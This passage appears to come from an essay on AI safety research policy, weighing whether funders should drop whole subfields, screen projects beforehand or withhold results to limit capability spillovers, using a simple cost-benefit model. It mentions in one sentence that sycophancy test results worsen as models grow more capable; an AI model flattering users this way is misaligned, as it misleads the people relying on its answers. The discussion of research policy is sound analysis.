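Funders can also judge whole subfields. Suppose one field in the model has 20 of the 100 projects and 8 of the 10 large spillovers. With h = 8 and no rivals, dropping the field gives a net benefit of 80 − 16 = 64, more than screening individual projects at 70 percent accuracy. If the field has only 2 of the 10 spillovers, the same proportion as everywhere else, dropping it gives a net benefit of 80 − 64 = 16, less than funding everything.

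A rule that judges whole fields requires less foresight about individual papers, and some fields clearly contribute more than others. Most of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue came from language modelling and computer systems, which was easy to predict. But these are also the fields where a rival is most likely to do the work anyway, so avoiding them usually achieves little. Within safety research, the usual labels may be too broad. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both belong to machine ethics, but ETHICS scores closely track capability, while results on the sycophancy test get worse as models become more capable. Hendrycks's advice to separate honesty from truthfulness is more useful than judging a whole field.

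Judging each project beforehand avoids rejecting a field's harmless work, but it requires the kind of prediction that people have found hardest. It makes most sense when the danger is clear from a project's purpose, as with a tool for finding software exploits, or when the researchers have an equally good alternative.

A reviewer who waits for results has much more evidence, including the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Suppose this evidence raises accuracy to 90 percent, and a withheld project keeps half its protective value because the team can share it privately with people who need it. With h = 8, the net benefit is then 83 without rivals and 31 with them. Dropping projects beforehand with the same accuracy would give 74 without rivals and 22 with them.

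Those figures are based on the assumption that withholding a result prevents its spillover, which is often false inside a frontier company. OpenAI reportedly kept its scaling-law results private for about six months, but its own researchers could use them during that time. Withholding may work better for academic or nonprofit groups that don't build frontier models, although people who leave them for a company take what they know with them.

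Small experiments can also make results look harmless. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla recipe would have seemed to bring no gain. By the time a team has results, it has spent months on the work and wants credit for it, so an outside reviewer would probably judge the risk more fairly.

What a team should withhold also depends on the danger. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but that some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private because attackers could learn from it. They also note that companies have commercial reasons to hide results from competitors, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company is withholding research to protect the public or its own lead.
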